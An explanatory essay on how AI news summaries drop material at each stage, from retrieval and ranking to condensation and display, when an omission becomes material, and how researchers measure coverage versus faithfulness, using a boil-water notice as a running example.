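# What AI news summaries leave out, and what follows when people rely on them

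## How an AI news summary is made and where material drops out

An AI news summary is a short account of one or more news stories that a computer program writes from other people's reporting. People use these summaries for news triage, which means deciding which news items deserve their attention. Editors, search engines and news aggregators have long done much of this triage for their audiences, and they leave things out too. An AI summarizer, meaning any tool that uses a language model to choose or condense news, often chooses and rewrites the news in one step, and the reader sees little more than the finished text and some links.

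Suppose a reader asks an assistant every morning for the news that matters. Today her local paper reports on its website that the water company has told households in three districts to boil their tap water until Friday. Whether the assistant's summary includes the warning depends on a series of steps, most of which she doesn't see.

### One article or the whole day's news

A language model is a program that calculates how likely each word or piece of a word is to come next in a text. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and calculating again. Developers set these probabilities by training the program on a very large amount of text, then train it further to follow instructions. Training stops at some date, so the model contains no information about later events. Other software has to put today's articles into its input.

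If the reader pastes in the water story and asks for a three-sentence summary, the article is the only source, and she can compare the summary with it. For a digest, which is a summary of many stories, someone or something must first choose which articles the model will work from, and the reader has no single document to check the result against.

Retrieval is the step in which a system searches for and fetches the documents it will summarize. Google's guide for website owners describes "retrieval-augmented generation", or grounding, as a process in which the search system fetches relevant and recent pages and the model writes from the information in them. Chatbots that answer news questions work in much the same order. *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure* (Minici, Consonni and colleagues, 2025) divides the process into querying the web, retrieving and ranking sources, and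 writing an answer, and calls it largely opaque. Outsiders mostly have to infer how these systems work from their output, although Google published a fuller description of its own process in November 2026.

### From publication to screen

A summarizer can draw only on pages it can access. Search companies run crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy their contents into an index, a database built for fast lookup. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be in that index and must qualify for a snippet, the few lines of text under a search result. The site's owner must also not have opted out through Google's setting for generative AI. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, reports that Google documented this setting in July 2026, with inclusion as the default. The setting applies to a whole domain, and Google has scheduled controls for single pages for March 2027.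 Until then, a local paper that wants to keep its investigations out of AI summaries without losing their snippets in ordinary search results has to withdraw its entire site from Google's AI features, including pages such as water notices.

Publishers can also wrongly believe they have opted out. Blocking Google-Extended, a separate control that covers other Google AI systems, does not remove a publisher from the summaries in search, as Jarboe (2026) points out in *What Top Stories Inside AI Overviews Means For Publishers And Brands*. Other publishers deal with Google directly, as the title of its *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026) indicates. Nothing on the screen shows a reader these arrangements, or that the assistant has no access to her local paper.

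Next, the assistant turns her request into searches. "The news that matters" names no topic, so the software must choose the search terms. Google's systems run several related searches at once, which the company calls query fan-out. In its example, the model expands a question about a lawn full of weeds into searches for herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention. A summary can therefore link to pages beyond the ten results of a classic search page. But each search returns only what matches it, so a search for the day's top headlines is unlikely to turn up a boil-water notice for three districts unless the software also adds the name of her town.

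The search may return only part of each article. For the summaries that appear above ordinary web results, the model writes from snippets of the ranked articles, according to Google documentation reproduced in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026). If the list of affected districts is in the ninth paragraph and the snippet comes from the first, the model doesn't receive the list. The links show the reader which pages the system used, but not which searches it ran or how much of each page the model received.

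Retrieval usually turns up more pages than the model can use, so a ranking system scores each one on signals such as how well it fits the query, how fresh it is and how good the source appears to be, then passes on the top pages. The cutoff matters as much as the order. Minici and colleagues asked each chatbot for ten articles per topic, reasoning that most people online do not look beyond ten results. On an ordinary results page, readers can still scroll or click through to the eleventh article. A summary that stops at ten omits it, and readers cannot tell whether the story was ranked too low or never written.

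A digest then has to fit the stories into a fixed number of places, although the amount of news changes from day to day. In Android Authority's *I automated my day with ChatGPT Scheduled Tasks* (June 2026), Dhruv Bhutani asked for the top five world stories and the top five technology stories every weekday, with two paragraphs and links for each. A digest with those limits leaves out four stories on a day with nine major world events, and includes trivia on a slow day. Bhutani was fairly happy with the result as a quick recap, but he noted that users have very little control over the skew of the news unless they write a detailed filtering prompt.

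Some of the places may also go to items other than news. A member of OpenAI's ChatGPT team suggested a prompt for a daily briefing, which a user copied into the forum thread *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?*. The prompt asks for four to six items and puts the next steps on the user's own recent projects first. The briefing may then leave out important news, such as an election or a boil-water notice, to make room for those projects.

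Personal data can help or harm the selection. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, the help page for a daily briefing feature that the company retired in mid-2026, lists the signals used to choose topics: saved memories, the user's ratings and requests, connected apps, and current news and trends. OpenAI wanted to balance familiar topics with new ones. An assistant that remembers the reader's address might well put the water notice at the top. But a record of past interests is a poor guide to a sudden local problem, since few people ask about their tap water before something is wrong with it. If the summary omits the story, she will find out only if she comes across it elsewhere.

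After the stories are chosen, the model condenses them. It might cut a 900-word report to two paragraphs totalling 150 words. The water story might become a single sentence saying that a company has warned customers of possible contamination. That sentence would be correct, but it would omit the districts and the end date. Of all the omissions in the process, this kind is the easiest to check, because the reader can click through to the missing facts if the digest links to the original report.

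Material can also drop out at the last stage, when the summary is displayed. Google can present sources as small icons within the text, as grouped cards or as carousels that the user has to expand. Its systems choose which links to show by balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. Readers can still open an expandable card, but they need some reason to tap it. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, a help page for users, warns that the summaries "can and will make mistakes" and recommends checking important information in more than one place. The warning is about errors. Checking other sources would also help with omissions, but a reader who sees nothing wrong with a summary has little reason to do it.

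### How the losses multiply

A worked example shows how much can disappear without any one step looking drastic. The percentages are illustrative and do not come from measurements. Suppose that the system has access to 80% of the material relevant to the reader, that retrieval and ranking pass on 70% of that, that the choice of stories keeps 50% of what is left, and that condensation preserves 60% of the content of the chosen stories. The share that reaches her is

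0.80 × 0.70 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.168,

or about 17%. Out of 1,000 relevant facts, 800 are accessible, 560 get through retrieval and ranking, 280 belong to stories that win a place, and 168 arrive. The multiplication is exact as long as each percentage refers to what survived the step before.

Improving the writing alone does not help much. Even perfect condensation would raise the total only to 28%, because the other 72% was lost before the model started writing. A reader who compares the digest with every linked article would also find only the 112 facts dropped from the chosen stories in the last step, because the 720 facts lost earlier are not in those articles.

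A digest can keep a low percentage of what comes in and still be good. Any newspaper editor discards most incoming material, and a digest that kept everything would be useless for triage. The digest should be judged by whether the 17% it keeps includes what the reader most needed. The percentage alone can't show this, because a boil-water notice and a celebrity's birthday count equally toward it.

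A story is also more likely to get through if several outlets report it. With the figures above, a single article has a 56% chance of getting through access, retrieval and ranking. If five outlets carry the same story and their articles succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.44⁵, or about 98%. This is somewhat too high, because outlets often reprint the same agency text, and their articles may then rank high or low together. A story that only one local paper has reported, such as the boil-water notice, still has a 56% chance.

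### The main product forms

How many of these steps apply depends on the product. A browser summary condenses an article that the reader has already chosen and opened, so material can drop out only during condensation and display, and the full text is on the same page. Google Chrome offers such summaries through its Gemini model. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) audited Chrome's tool and two other browser tools in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*.

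Notification summaries condense the alerts that news apps send to a phone. Apple's *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, the 2026 version of its phone software, describes summaries of long or stacked notifications. The phone can also move alerts it classes as priority to the top of the stack, and an optional mode silences the less important ones. An alert is often just a headline, so a summary of several alerts shortens text that was already a summary. Apple switched the feature off for news apps in January 2025 after a handful of botched summaries went viral. When it returned in a test version of iOS 26, it carried a warning, which 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* quotes: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information." Like Google's warning, it concerns distortion. The silencing mode carries a different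 risk, because it may silence an alert the user wanted to hear.

With a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini app, the reader asks a question and gets an answer in prose. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter from Oxford's Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre, found that people use chatbots to get the latest news, to summarize it and, most often, to ask follow-up questions. A follow-up question can recover much of what the summary left out. If the answer mentions a water warning, the reader can ask which districts it covers. But she can't ask about a warning she has never heard of, though she might come across it by asking about her town.

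Search summaries appear on the results page. Google shows its version, AI Overviews, only when its systems predict that a summary will add something to the ordinary results, and its treatment of news has been changing. In June 2026 the Reuters Institute reported that Google disabled the summaries for certain news queries, particularly breaking news, and instead showed a row of original articles labeled Top Stories. By August, Jarboe found Top Stories inside AI Overviews on 15.5% of trending news queries in the United States. A person who searches for news may therefore get a summary, a summary that includes news articles, or no summary. Google's conversational search, AI Mode, can give a different answer with different links, since it and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques.

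Scheduled digests go through every step while the reader is asleep or at work. ChatGPT now offers them through scheduled tasks, which replaced Pulse. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a help page from late 2026, limits free users to one run of a recurring task per day, while eligible paid plans can run one every hour. A story that breaks after a free user's morning briefing therefore waits until the next day. Each run also adds to the same conversation, and Bhutani warned in his Android Authority test that in a very long thread the model may stop following the original instructions, such as a request to cover local news.

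The same feature can watch for changes and send a notification only when it detects a relevant update. Bhutani set it to follow a software project for critical security fixes. He heard nothing for several days and assumed there was no new code. On the fifth day, he received a notification about a major security patch. When he asked why it had taken so long, ChatGPT replied that the project had received only minor patches, which did not warrant a notification. He was pleased with that answer, and the threshold was probably right for critical fixes, but he learned about the minor patches only because he asked.

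## When leaving something out counts as an omission

Bhutani didn't mind missing the minor software patches, because he had wanted to hear about critical fixes, but the woman whose assistant leaves out the boil-water notice would mind a great deal. Both summaries contain an omission, because each left out something that was available that day. Only hers is a material omission, which is one that changes what the reader would believe or do about something they care about.

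In *Dont ignore omissions!*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter uses "omission" more narrowly, for cases in which a text leaves out important information. He argues that most generated texts are summaries and should contain what their purpose requires. Adding unimportant material can make them less useful. He also searched the papers of ACL 2025, a large conference on language processing, and found 96 that mentioned hallucination, the usual term for fabrication by a model, and none that mentioned omission.

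### Compression, fabrication, framing and refusal

"Boil tap water until Friday in Ashby, Holm and Denton" is a good compression of the water story. It drops the company's name and apology, but a resident who reads it knows what to do. A summary without the district names would omit something she needs. If the summarizer writes "until Sunday", it has fabricated a date, and anyone with the article can point to the wrong word. According to *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), omissions are hard to verify because there is no wrong word to point to.

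Fabrication and omission don't always occur together. *Bias in News Summarization* (Steen and Markert, 2024) tested the models of the time for gender bias and found evidence of it in the content they made up, but very little in the content they selected from the source text.

Framing is harder to separate from omission. A summary can contain every fact and still reassure people too much if it opens with the company's quick response and puts the contamination last. Often the slant also depends on what is missing. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites Pastorino and Moosavi's finding that AI-written news summaries frame events through both selective emphasis and omission.

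A refusal to summarize something counts as an omission when the reader isn't told about it. If an assistant replies that it can't summarize an article, the reader knows what is missing and can look elsewhere. But when a digest skips a sensitive subject without saying so, she can't tell whether there was no news on it or the digest left it out.

### A test for material omissions

The test compares what a reader would believe or do after reading the summary as written with what they would believe or do if the missing item were added. Almost any fact changes some belief slightly, so the size of the change matters too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, grades omissions as critical, supporting or peripheral.

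European consumer law contains a similar test. Under an article on *Misleading omissions* in an EU directive, a business misleads if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs, and this causes, or is likely to cause, the consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The article allows for "the limitations of the communication medium". News summaries deserve the same allowance, because adding one item usually means dropping another. The fairest way to judge a summary is therefore to compare it with the best summary of the same length.

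Lee and colleagues ran a version of the test on 300 quarterly filings from large American companies. They had a model condense sections of each filing to about 4% of their length. Two other AI models read either the original or the summary and judged whether it supported a bearish, neutral or bullish view. The summary changed the judgment for 31.5% of the filings. Some of these changes were noise, since the same models changed their judgment for 7.0% of filings when they reread the original.

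The researchers also measured smaller shifts in belief. Suppose a model puts 20% on bearish, 30% on neutral and 50% on bullish after reading the original, and 30%, 30% and 40% after reading the summary. Its verdict is still bullish, but ten percentage points have moved from bullish to bearish. On average, about 15 points moved after summarizing and 5 after rereading.

Where a summary had changed the judgment, the researchers then restored the caveats and comparisons it had dropped. This brought back the original judgment in 37% of cases, compared with 16% to 19% when they added the same number of random or boilerplate facts. The restored summaries exceeded the length limit, but lack of space was not the whole problem. Telling the summarizer to keep the context of each main point reduced the share of changed judgments from 31.5% to 21.2%, at almost the same length. The readers in this experiment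 were AI models and the texts were financial, so the percentages may be quite different for people reading news.

### Four hard cases

Suppose an article reports that a drug restored memory in mice, and the summary leaves out "in mice". A reader whose father has dementia might call the father's doctor because of it. The omission is material, and lack of space is a poor excuse for dropping two words. The omission also comes close to fabrication, because most readers will assume the sentence is about people. Peters and Chin-Yee found in 2025 that AI summaries of scientific studies often omit such limits and overgeneralize the conclusions.

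In the securities case *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a "pure omission" does not violate a central antifraud rule, but that a half-truth can. The court described half-truths as representations that "state the truth only so far as it goes", as quoted by the legal site JD Supra. A summary that describes the memory drug without saying it was tested in mice is a half-truth, while a digest that never mentions the drug is a pure omission.

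A missing denial is less clear. Suppose that prosecutors charge a mayor with taking bribes, and the summary leaves out that she denies it. Guilty and innocent people both tend to deny charges, so a bare denial is weak evidence. Say a reader thinks the mayor is 50% likely to be guilty, and assume for illustration that 90% of guilty people and 99% of innocent people would deny the charge. After the reader learns of the denial, the probability of guilt is

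(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48.

A shift of two points is hardly material. But the reader may also care whether the mayor contests the charge, and the denial settles that question. A denial with an alibi could change the reader's view of the mayor's guilt as well. The test also ignores the mayor's interest. Reporters include denials partly out of fairness to the accused, and dropping one can be unfair to the mayor even if no reader's opinion changes.

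If a national news digest leaves out a boil-water notice for the three districts, the omission is material to residents, who would have changed what they drink, but to almost no one else. Whether the digest is at fault depends on what it offered its readers. The editor of a national bulletin can reasonably leave the notice out, and a standard based on the average consumer would probably support that choice. An assistant that has a resident's address and offers her the news that matters has less of an excuse. In Mondaq's account of the *Macquarie* ruling, a pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no special significance. A promise to watch local news would give the assistant's silence that significance.

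Readers can also ask for gaps. Suppose the woman tells her assistant to leave out a murder trial because it upsets her. Each day's testimony might change her beliefs about the case, but she has chosen not to follow it and knows what she is missing, so the omission isn't a fault. *Auditing News Curation Systems* (Bandy and Diakopoulos, 2019) describes a similar choice, which Apple News users make when they block an outlet. But if the defendant escapes and the police tell people in her town to stay indoors, she would surely want to know, and she didn't have that in mind when she made the request.

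### Whose interests set the standard

A warning about the escape would go against the reader's stated wishes but serve her needs. Newspaper editors also had to weigh readers' wishes against their needs. David Manning White's *The "Gatekeeper"* (1950, reprinted in 1964) examines how one editor chose stories. That editor said readers were entitled both to "news that pleases them" and to news that informs them about the world. Gieber (1956) wrote that editors choosing from news agency reports should ideally pick items that suit readers' "needs". But when he studied editors at 16 Wisconsin dailies, he found that they had no "real perception of their audience", as White recounts in the reprint.

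An assistant may have more information about its reader than those editors had about theirs. Her stated wishes are the easiest standard to follow and to check, but a summary based only on them would miss dangers like the tainted water. A summary based on her needs would include such dangers, but someone else would have to decide what she needs, and an assistant that overrode her instructions every day would be useless. A reasonable compromise is to follow her instructions except when a story bears directly on her safety or on something else she would plainly want to protect, such as her savings.

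The public's interest can differ from both. If a reader doesn't care about her council's budget, her digest can skip it without making a material omission. But if most residents' digests skip it, fewer people will be able to question the council, even though each resident got what they wanted. A test that considers one reader at a time can't detect this loss. In *Search as News Curator*, Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019) limited their audit of Google to "hard news" with broad social impact because they saw a greater public interest in diverse information about it than about sports or celebrities.

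### Types of omission

Researchers can also sort omissions by what is missing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning About the Unsaid*, propose eight types. They sampled 500 English and 500 Chinese items from collections of social media posts and fact-checking pages, which they call news articles. Their system compared each item with earlier coverage of related topics, and a language model listed apparent omissions. A model then sorted these in batches of 25 items and merged the resulting categories. In a longer version of the water story, the eight types might look like this (the examples are invented):

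| Type | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | Background | This is the third warning this year |
| Complexity | Details that complicate the picture | Two laboratories got different results |
| Comparative | Figures for comparison | Bacteria levels were four times the usual level |
| Impact | Likely consequences | Schools in the area will close |
| Accountability | Who is responsible | The company had postponed repairs |
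| Severity | Signs of how serious it is | Eleven people are in hospital |
| Stakeholder | Other viewpoints and reactions | Residents dispute the company's account |
| Political context | Political background or motives | The council will soon vote on the company's contract |

These types come from news items and posts, and omissions in AI summaries may follow a different pattern. Several of the original definitions also include a motive, such as leaving out comparative data to exaggerate a claim, partly because the prompt told the model that the omissions were intentional. For example, when a Nanjing power company posted about an inspection of its local lines, the system flagged the post for omitting a government statement about tight electricity supplies in southern China and gave the motive as avoiding public concern. A simpler explanation is that the company had no need to discuss the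 national supply in a post about a line inspection.

If the motives are set aside, the eight types can serve as a checklist for a single story. Leaving out the mayor's denial is a stakeholder omission, and leaving out "in mice" fits best under complexity. Wang and colleagues found relatively more complexity omissions in real news, and relatively more comparative and stakeholder omissions in misinformation. None of the types covers a story that is left out entirely, like the boil-water notice missing from the national digest.

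### The objection that editors have always done this

Editors discarded most of the news long before language models existed. White measured how much one editor discarded during a week in February 1949. The editor, whom White calls "Mr. Gates", handled wire news for a morning paper in the American Midwest and put every agency dispatch he rejected into a box. At one o'clock, with his pages finished, he went through the box and wrote a reason on each piece if he could remember one. He used 1,297 of the roughly 12,400 column inches that came in that week, about a tenth.

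In 910 cases the editor's reasons were mostly practical. He had no room, preferred another agency's version, or was waiting for later news. In another 423 cases he thought the story wasn't worth reporting. His notes included "Propaganda", "He's too Red" and "Don't care for suicides". He admitted to a prejudice against "a publicity-seeking minority with headquarters in Rome", and he rejected three agencies' versions of a Catholic cardinal's complaint about the agencies' own reporting. On one dispatch he wrote "I missed this one." White concluded that the selection of news was "highly subjective".

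Later filters were selective too. In late 2017, Trielli and Diakopoulos ran 188 news-related searches on Google, repeating each one every minute for at least a day, and recorded the three articles in the Top Stories box. Of the 678 sources, 20 received 52.1% of all appearances, and CNN, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* together received 23.0%. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (Hernandes and Corsi, 2024) also found significant concentration in Brazil, the UK and the US. In Apple News, editors chose the stories in one section and an algorithm chose those in another. Bandy and Diakopoulos found that the top three sources supplied 23.7% of the editors' stories and 45.2% of the algorithm's.

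AI summarizers should therefore be compared with these filters rather than with complete coverage, as Minici and colleagues did when they compared chatbots with Google News. The objection refutes the claim that omission itself is new, but it doesn't show that every filter is equally good. For example, *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models use less local and less diverse news than search engines do.

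### What an editor offers that a summarizer may not

A newspaper reader can see the headlines of the stories she skips, but Gates's readers could do this only for the tenth that he printed. They had no more access to the rest than a chatbot's users have to the articles it drops. Google's Top Stories box also showed only three links at first glance. Still, someone who reads one story on a page of twenty headlines knows about the other nineteen, while a summarizer that gives her a digest of five stories has made most of those choices for her. The summarizer's rejects may also be harder to study than Gates's, all of which White had. *Robo-Reporters* (2026) compared four designs of AI agent as news gatekeepers, and only one let the researchers track which sources the agent had consulted.

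A named editor is supposed to answer for these choices but may not explain them. According to Bandy and Diakopoulos, Apple's editors chose five top stories from 100 to 200 pitches a day. The Columbia Journalism Review reported complaints that their choices between outlets were "sometimes hard to understand", while some large publishers could pitch to them through dedicated Slack channels. Gates gave his reasons from memory at the end of his shift. A chatbot will also give a reason if a user asks, as ChatGPT did for Bhutani. Either explanation may not match what actually happened. People can complain to an AI company, as they can to a newspaper, but they can't find the person there who rejected a particular story and ask them to defend the decision.

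Regular readers can learn a newspaper's slant and allow for it. Gates, a newspaper editor, had fairly steady tastes: he preferred conservative stories and disliked statistics. His threshold was less steady, since a story that might make the front page at 8 p.m. might not be worth the remaining space at 11. An AI summarizer's slant may change. Lee and colleagues found that some models' summaries of company reports made judgments more bearish, while other models' summaries made them more bullish. If news summaries behave similarly, a reader whose assistant switches to a new model could get a new slant without notice.

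Disclosure would help, and one American regulator has suggested that the law may require it. In February 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to Apple about reports that Apple News favoured left-wing outlets. He argued that failing to disclose ideological favouritism could be a "material omission" if the practice contradicted consumers' reasonable expectations. The omitted information in his argument is the selection policy, not any particular story. Ferguson wrote that the FTC is not the "speech police", according to the Associated Press' *Trump's FTC chief says he's not the 'speech police'* (2026). His evidence was thin. He relied on research by a pro-Trump group and cited no specific term that Apple might have broken, according to Ars Technica's *Trump FTC wants Apple News to promote more Fox News and Breitbart stories* (2026).

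A skewed selection alone doesn't prove favouritism. In the Google audit, left-leaning sources supplied 3.2 times as many articles as right-leaning ones, but they also supplied 2.2 times as many in a much wider sample of online news about the same subjects. Some of the skew was therefore in the available news before Google selected anything.

Rival outlets can catch what one editor misses, provided they don't all rely on the same source. Whitney (1982) describes a study of 24 Iowa dailies that relied on one Associated Press wire for news from outside their areas. The mix of subjects they printed closely followed the mix on the wire, scoring .915 for agreement, where 1 is perfect. The score compares proportions of subjects, so one paper could still have printed a story that another left out. *More of the same*, an audit with 1,598 American participants, found a similar tendency online, where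 Google, Google News, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter strongly homogenized the top results people saw.

For a boil-water notice, the most useful alternative to an AI summary is the local paper, and researchers disagree about how well older aggregators direct readers to it. A study led by Sean Fischer, as reported by Penn Today, found that Google News ranked national outlets above local ones even in searches on local topics. Magnusson (2021), replying for Google in *Local News in Google News*, said that an error had heavily biased the study's measure of inequality.

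Personalized digests also make it harder for readers to alert each other to omissions. Bandy and Diakopoulos found little or no sign that Apple News adapted its stories to the user or the location, so users largely missed the same stories, and anyone who noticed a gap could tell the others. Gates's 30,000 subscribers also got the same front page. When an assistant writes a separate digest for each person, the woman's neighbour may receive the water notice while she doesn't, and neither has a reason to compare digests.

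## Why a summary can pass an accuracy check and still omit what matters

An automatic accuracy check would not alert either neighbour. Such a check compares each statement in a digest with the source articles. If the digest leaves out the water notice, there is no statement about it to check. Researchers therefore score accuracy and completeness separately, and a summary can do very well on one and badly on the other.

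### Faithfulness and coverage

Faithfulness is the share of a summary's statements that its source supports:

faithfulness = supported statements in the summary / all statements in the summary

Coverage is the share of the source's important facts that the summary includes:

coverage = important source facts in the summary / all important source facts

The faithfulness formula counts only what is in the summary, so a missing fact can't lower the score. Suppose the local paper's report on the water notice contains ten facts, and a resident needs four of them.

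| Fact in the report | Does a resident need it? | Is it in the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Households must boil their tap water | Yes | Yes |
| The order covers Ashby, Holm and Denton | Yes | No |
| It lasts until Friday | Yes | No |
| The library is giving out bottled water | Yes | No |
| A pump failed at a treatment plant | No | Yes |
| The company has apologised | No | Yes |
| Repairs will cost £2 million | No | Yes |
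| The regulator has opened an inquiry | No | Yes |
| The plant opened in 1974 | No | No |
| The company's director visited the plant | No | No |

The report supports all five statements in the summary, so faithfulness is 100%. The summary includes one of the four key facts, so key-fact coverage is 25%. An Ashby resident who reads the summary learns what the repairs will cost but not that the order applies to her street.

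Another five-fact summary might include all four key facts but give the wrong opening year for the plant. Its faithfulness would be 80% and its key-fact coverage 100%. An accuracy check would rank it below the first summary, although it is far more useful to a resident. A summarizer could also raise its faithfulness by leaving out every statement it might get wrong, since even a single sentence reporting the company's apology would score 100%.

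Coverage has the opposite weakness, because a copy of the whole article would score 100% on both coverage and faithfulness. *FineSurE* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a third measure, conciseness, the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact. It calls coverage "completeness" and measures faithfulness by sentence. A summary can also score higher on completeness than on faithfulness. In the paper's example, the summary includes three of the four key facts, but only one of its three sentences is factually correct.

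Real accuracy checkers judge coverage as poorly as the formula suggests. Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025), in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, asked people to mark the main arguments in political opinion articles. The researchers then built 370 summaries with known numbers of correct, missing and false points, and tested whether existing tools could pick the better of two. AlignScore, an accuracy checker, picked the more faithful summary in 77% of pairs but the one with better coverage in only 50%, no better than guessing. MiniCheck, another accuracy checker, scored 75% and 44%. An accuracy figure for news summaries, such as the 82.8% that Xia and colleagues reported for browser tools, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts missing facts.

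Research on language models has concentrated on accuracy. In February 2026, Reiter reported that a keyword search of papers at ACL 2025 found 96 on hallucination and none on omission. The same search of EMNLP 2025, another large language-processing conference, found 64 on hallucination and one on omission. In an archive of the field's papers from early 2024, the ratio was only about five to one. The searches probably miss some work that uses words such as "completeness" or "coverage", but vocabulary alone is unlikely to explain such a large imbalance. Reiter suspects that many researchers prefer the problem that is easier to measure. He contrasts this with a medical study by Wu and colleagues, in which language models gave potentially seriously harmful responses in 23% of 100 real cases, and 76% of those responses were omissions.

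### How researchers measure coverage

One method splits the source into single facts and checks whether the summary contains or implies each of them. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) automated this method in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*. A language model breaks the source texts and the answer into short statements, so that "George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* and *1984*" becomes two facts. It discards source statements that have little to do with the user's question, then compares the remaining statements in pairs to see whether one implies the other. The number of comparisons grows quickly, from 190 for ten source facts and five summary facts to 13,900 for 100 source facts and 20 summary facts.

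The score also depends on how finely the model splits the text. If the three districts in the water notice count as three facts, the resident's list grows from four facts to six, and the same summary's coverage falls from 25% to 17%. Splitting can separate a statement from the context that gives it meaning. When Dejl and colleagues checked 50 outputs of this method by hand, 48% were fully correct.

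Counting facts treats the district names and the bottled water as equally important. The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in 2004, weights facts by human judgement. Several people summarize the same text, and the weight of a fact is the number of their summaries that contain it. Suppose four editors summarize the water report. All four include the order to boil water and the districts, three include the end date, one includes the bottled water, and none includes any other fact. The weights add up to 12. The summary in the table has only the order to boil water, which has a weight of 4, so its weighted coverage is 4/12, or 33%.

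Those weights reflect what the editors thought most readers needed. A resident whose stove is broken would weight the bottled water much more heavily. The method is also slow because people have to write several new summaries for every story. *UniSumEval* (2024) reduces the work by having language models propose the key facts, which people then check for significance, correctness and relevance. Removing people altogether makes the scores less reliable. Song and colleagues compared their automatic coverage scores with human scores for summaries of news articles. The correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.69 when people had written the key facts and 0.57 when GPT-4 had.

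Another approach is to check whether a summary answers the questions a good one should, such as "Which districts does the order cover?" and "When does it end?" Evaluators can choose questions that suit the text's purpose and give partial credit for partial answers. But leaving out the bottled water doesn't lower a summary's score if nobody thought to ask about it. Dejl and colleagues tested a question-based method in which a model draws the questions from the texts, and the method's output was fully correct in 66% of the examples they checked by hand.

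The simplest method is to give a language model the source and the summary and ask it what is missing. In the same hand check, its output was fully correct 88% of the time. Its results depended more on the choice of model than those of the question-based method, and it sometimes failed to match facts in long texts when the wording differed. When the researchers applied their best version of each method to answers written by the model gpt-oss-120b, average coverage was 71% with the question-based method and 83% with the direct one. They think the questions probably covered more of the small facts.

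### Who decides what is important

Both the human and automatic methods need someone to decide which facts count. Dejl and colleagues consider it practically impossible to identify a definitive set of facts that an answer should contain. In the water example, the right set depends on the reader. An investor in the water company might choose the pump failure, the repair cost, the inquiry and the affected districts as the four key facts. The summary that scored 25% for a resident would score 75% for the investor.

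Even people in the same profession can disagree about what matters in a summary. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 18 experts rated the importance of questions that a summary in their field might answer. The average correlation between two experts' ratings was 0.60 for meeting transcripts and 0.46 for abstracts of medical trials, but only 0.16 for discussion sections of astrophysics papers. Agreement on the astrophysics papers may have been lower partly because few people summarize just the discussion section of a paper.

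The same experiment tested what language models treat as important. The researchers asked 13 models for summaries of between 10 and 200 words and tracked which questions each summary still answered as the limit shrank. Each model's priorities were very consistent from one run to the next, but their average correlation with the experts' ratings was only 0.24. Physicians rated the question about a trial's statistical results five out of five for importance, while the models' summaries gave it the equivalent of about 2.5. When researchers asked GPT-4o directly what was important, its ratings matched the experts' better (0.53) than the priorities in its summaries did (0.25). A model can apparently rate a fact as important and still leave it out. These models date from 2024 or earlier and the texts were technical, so the figures for current models and news could be quite different.

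*OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding omissions in AI-written hospital summaries, learns which sentences matter from clinicians' earlier summaries. It ranks the sentences in a patient's records by importance, and a language model then checks whether the new summary covers the top ones. This seems reasonable in a hospital, where the old and new summaries serve the same purpose. A news version trained on old front pages would also learn the editors' habits, including those of an editor like Gates, who disliked statistics.

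Written definitions of each level of importance can make the grading more consistent. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the August 2026 study of clinical notes, two models without definitions barely agreed on how much each detail mattered, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With written definitions, two graders reached 0.66, although the models and the set of details were also different. Definitions are easier to write for a clinical note, which has one main purpose, than for a news story that residents, investors and voters all read.

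### Testing whether a summary depends on a fact

Once someone has chosen a fact, a method called COVERAGE-TRACE can test for it without asking a model for an opinion. Karkehabadi and colleagues, who published it in November 2026, start from the idea that changing a fact in the source should matter more to a summary that contains the fact than to one that omits it. One of their examples comes from a discussion of schools, in which a speaker says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. The method works as follows:

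1. Choose the fact to test, here "nearly three quarters".
2. Make a copy of the source in which a plausible alternative, such as "nearly two thirds", replaces that fact.
3. Have a language model calculate how probable the finished summary is, given the original source and then given the altered one. The summary stays the same, word for word.
4. Subtract the second result from the first. A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a small one suggests that it doesn't.
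5. Repeat with up to three different replacements and average the results.

In step 3, the model calculates the average log-probability of the summary's tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁)

Here X is the source, S is the summary, T is its number of tokens, and each token's probability depends on the source and the tokens before it. If X′ is the altered source, the drop is

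Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a summary containing "nearly three quarters" scores −1.20 with the original source and −1.35 with the altered one, a drop of 0.15. A summary that says only "a large share" might go from −1.25 to −1.26, a drop of 0.01. The smaller drop indicates that the second summary omitted something.

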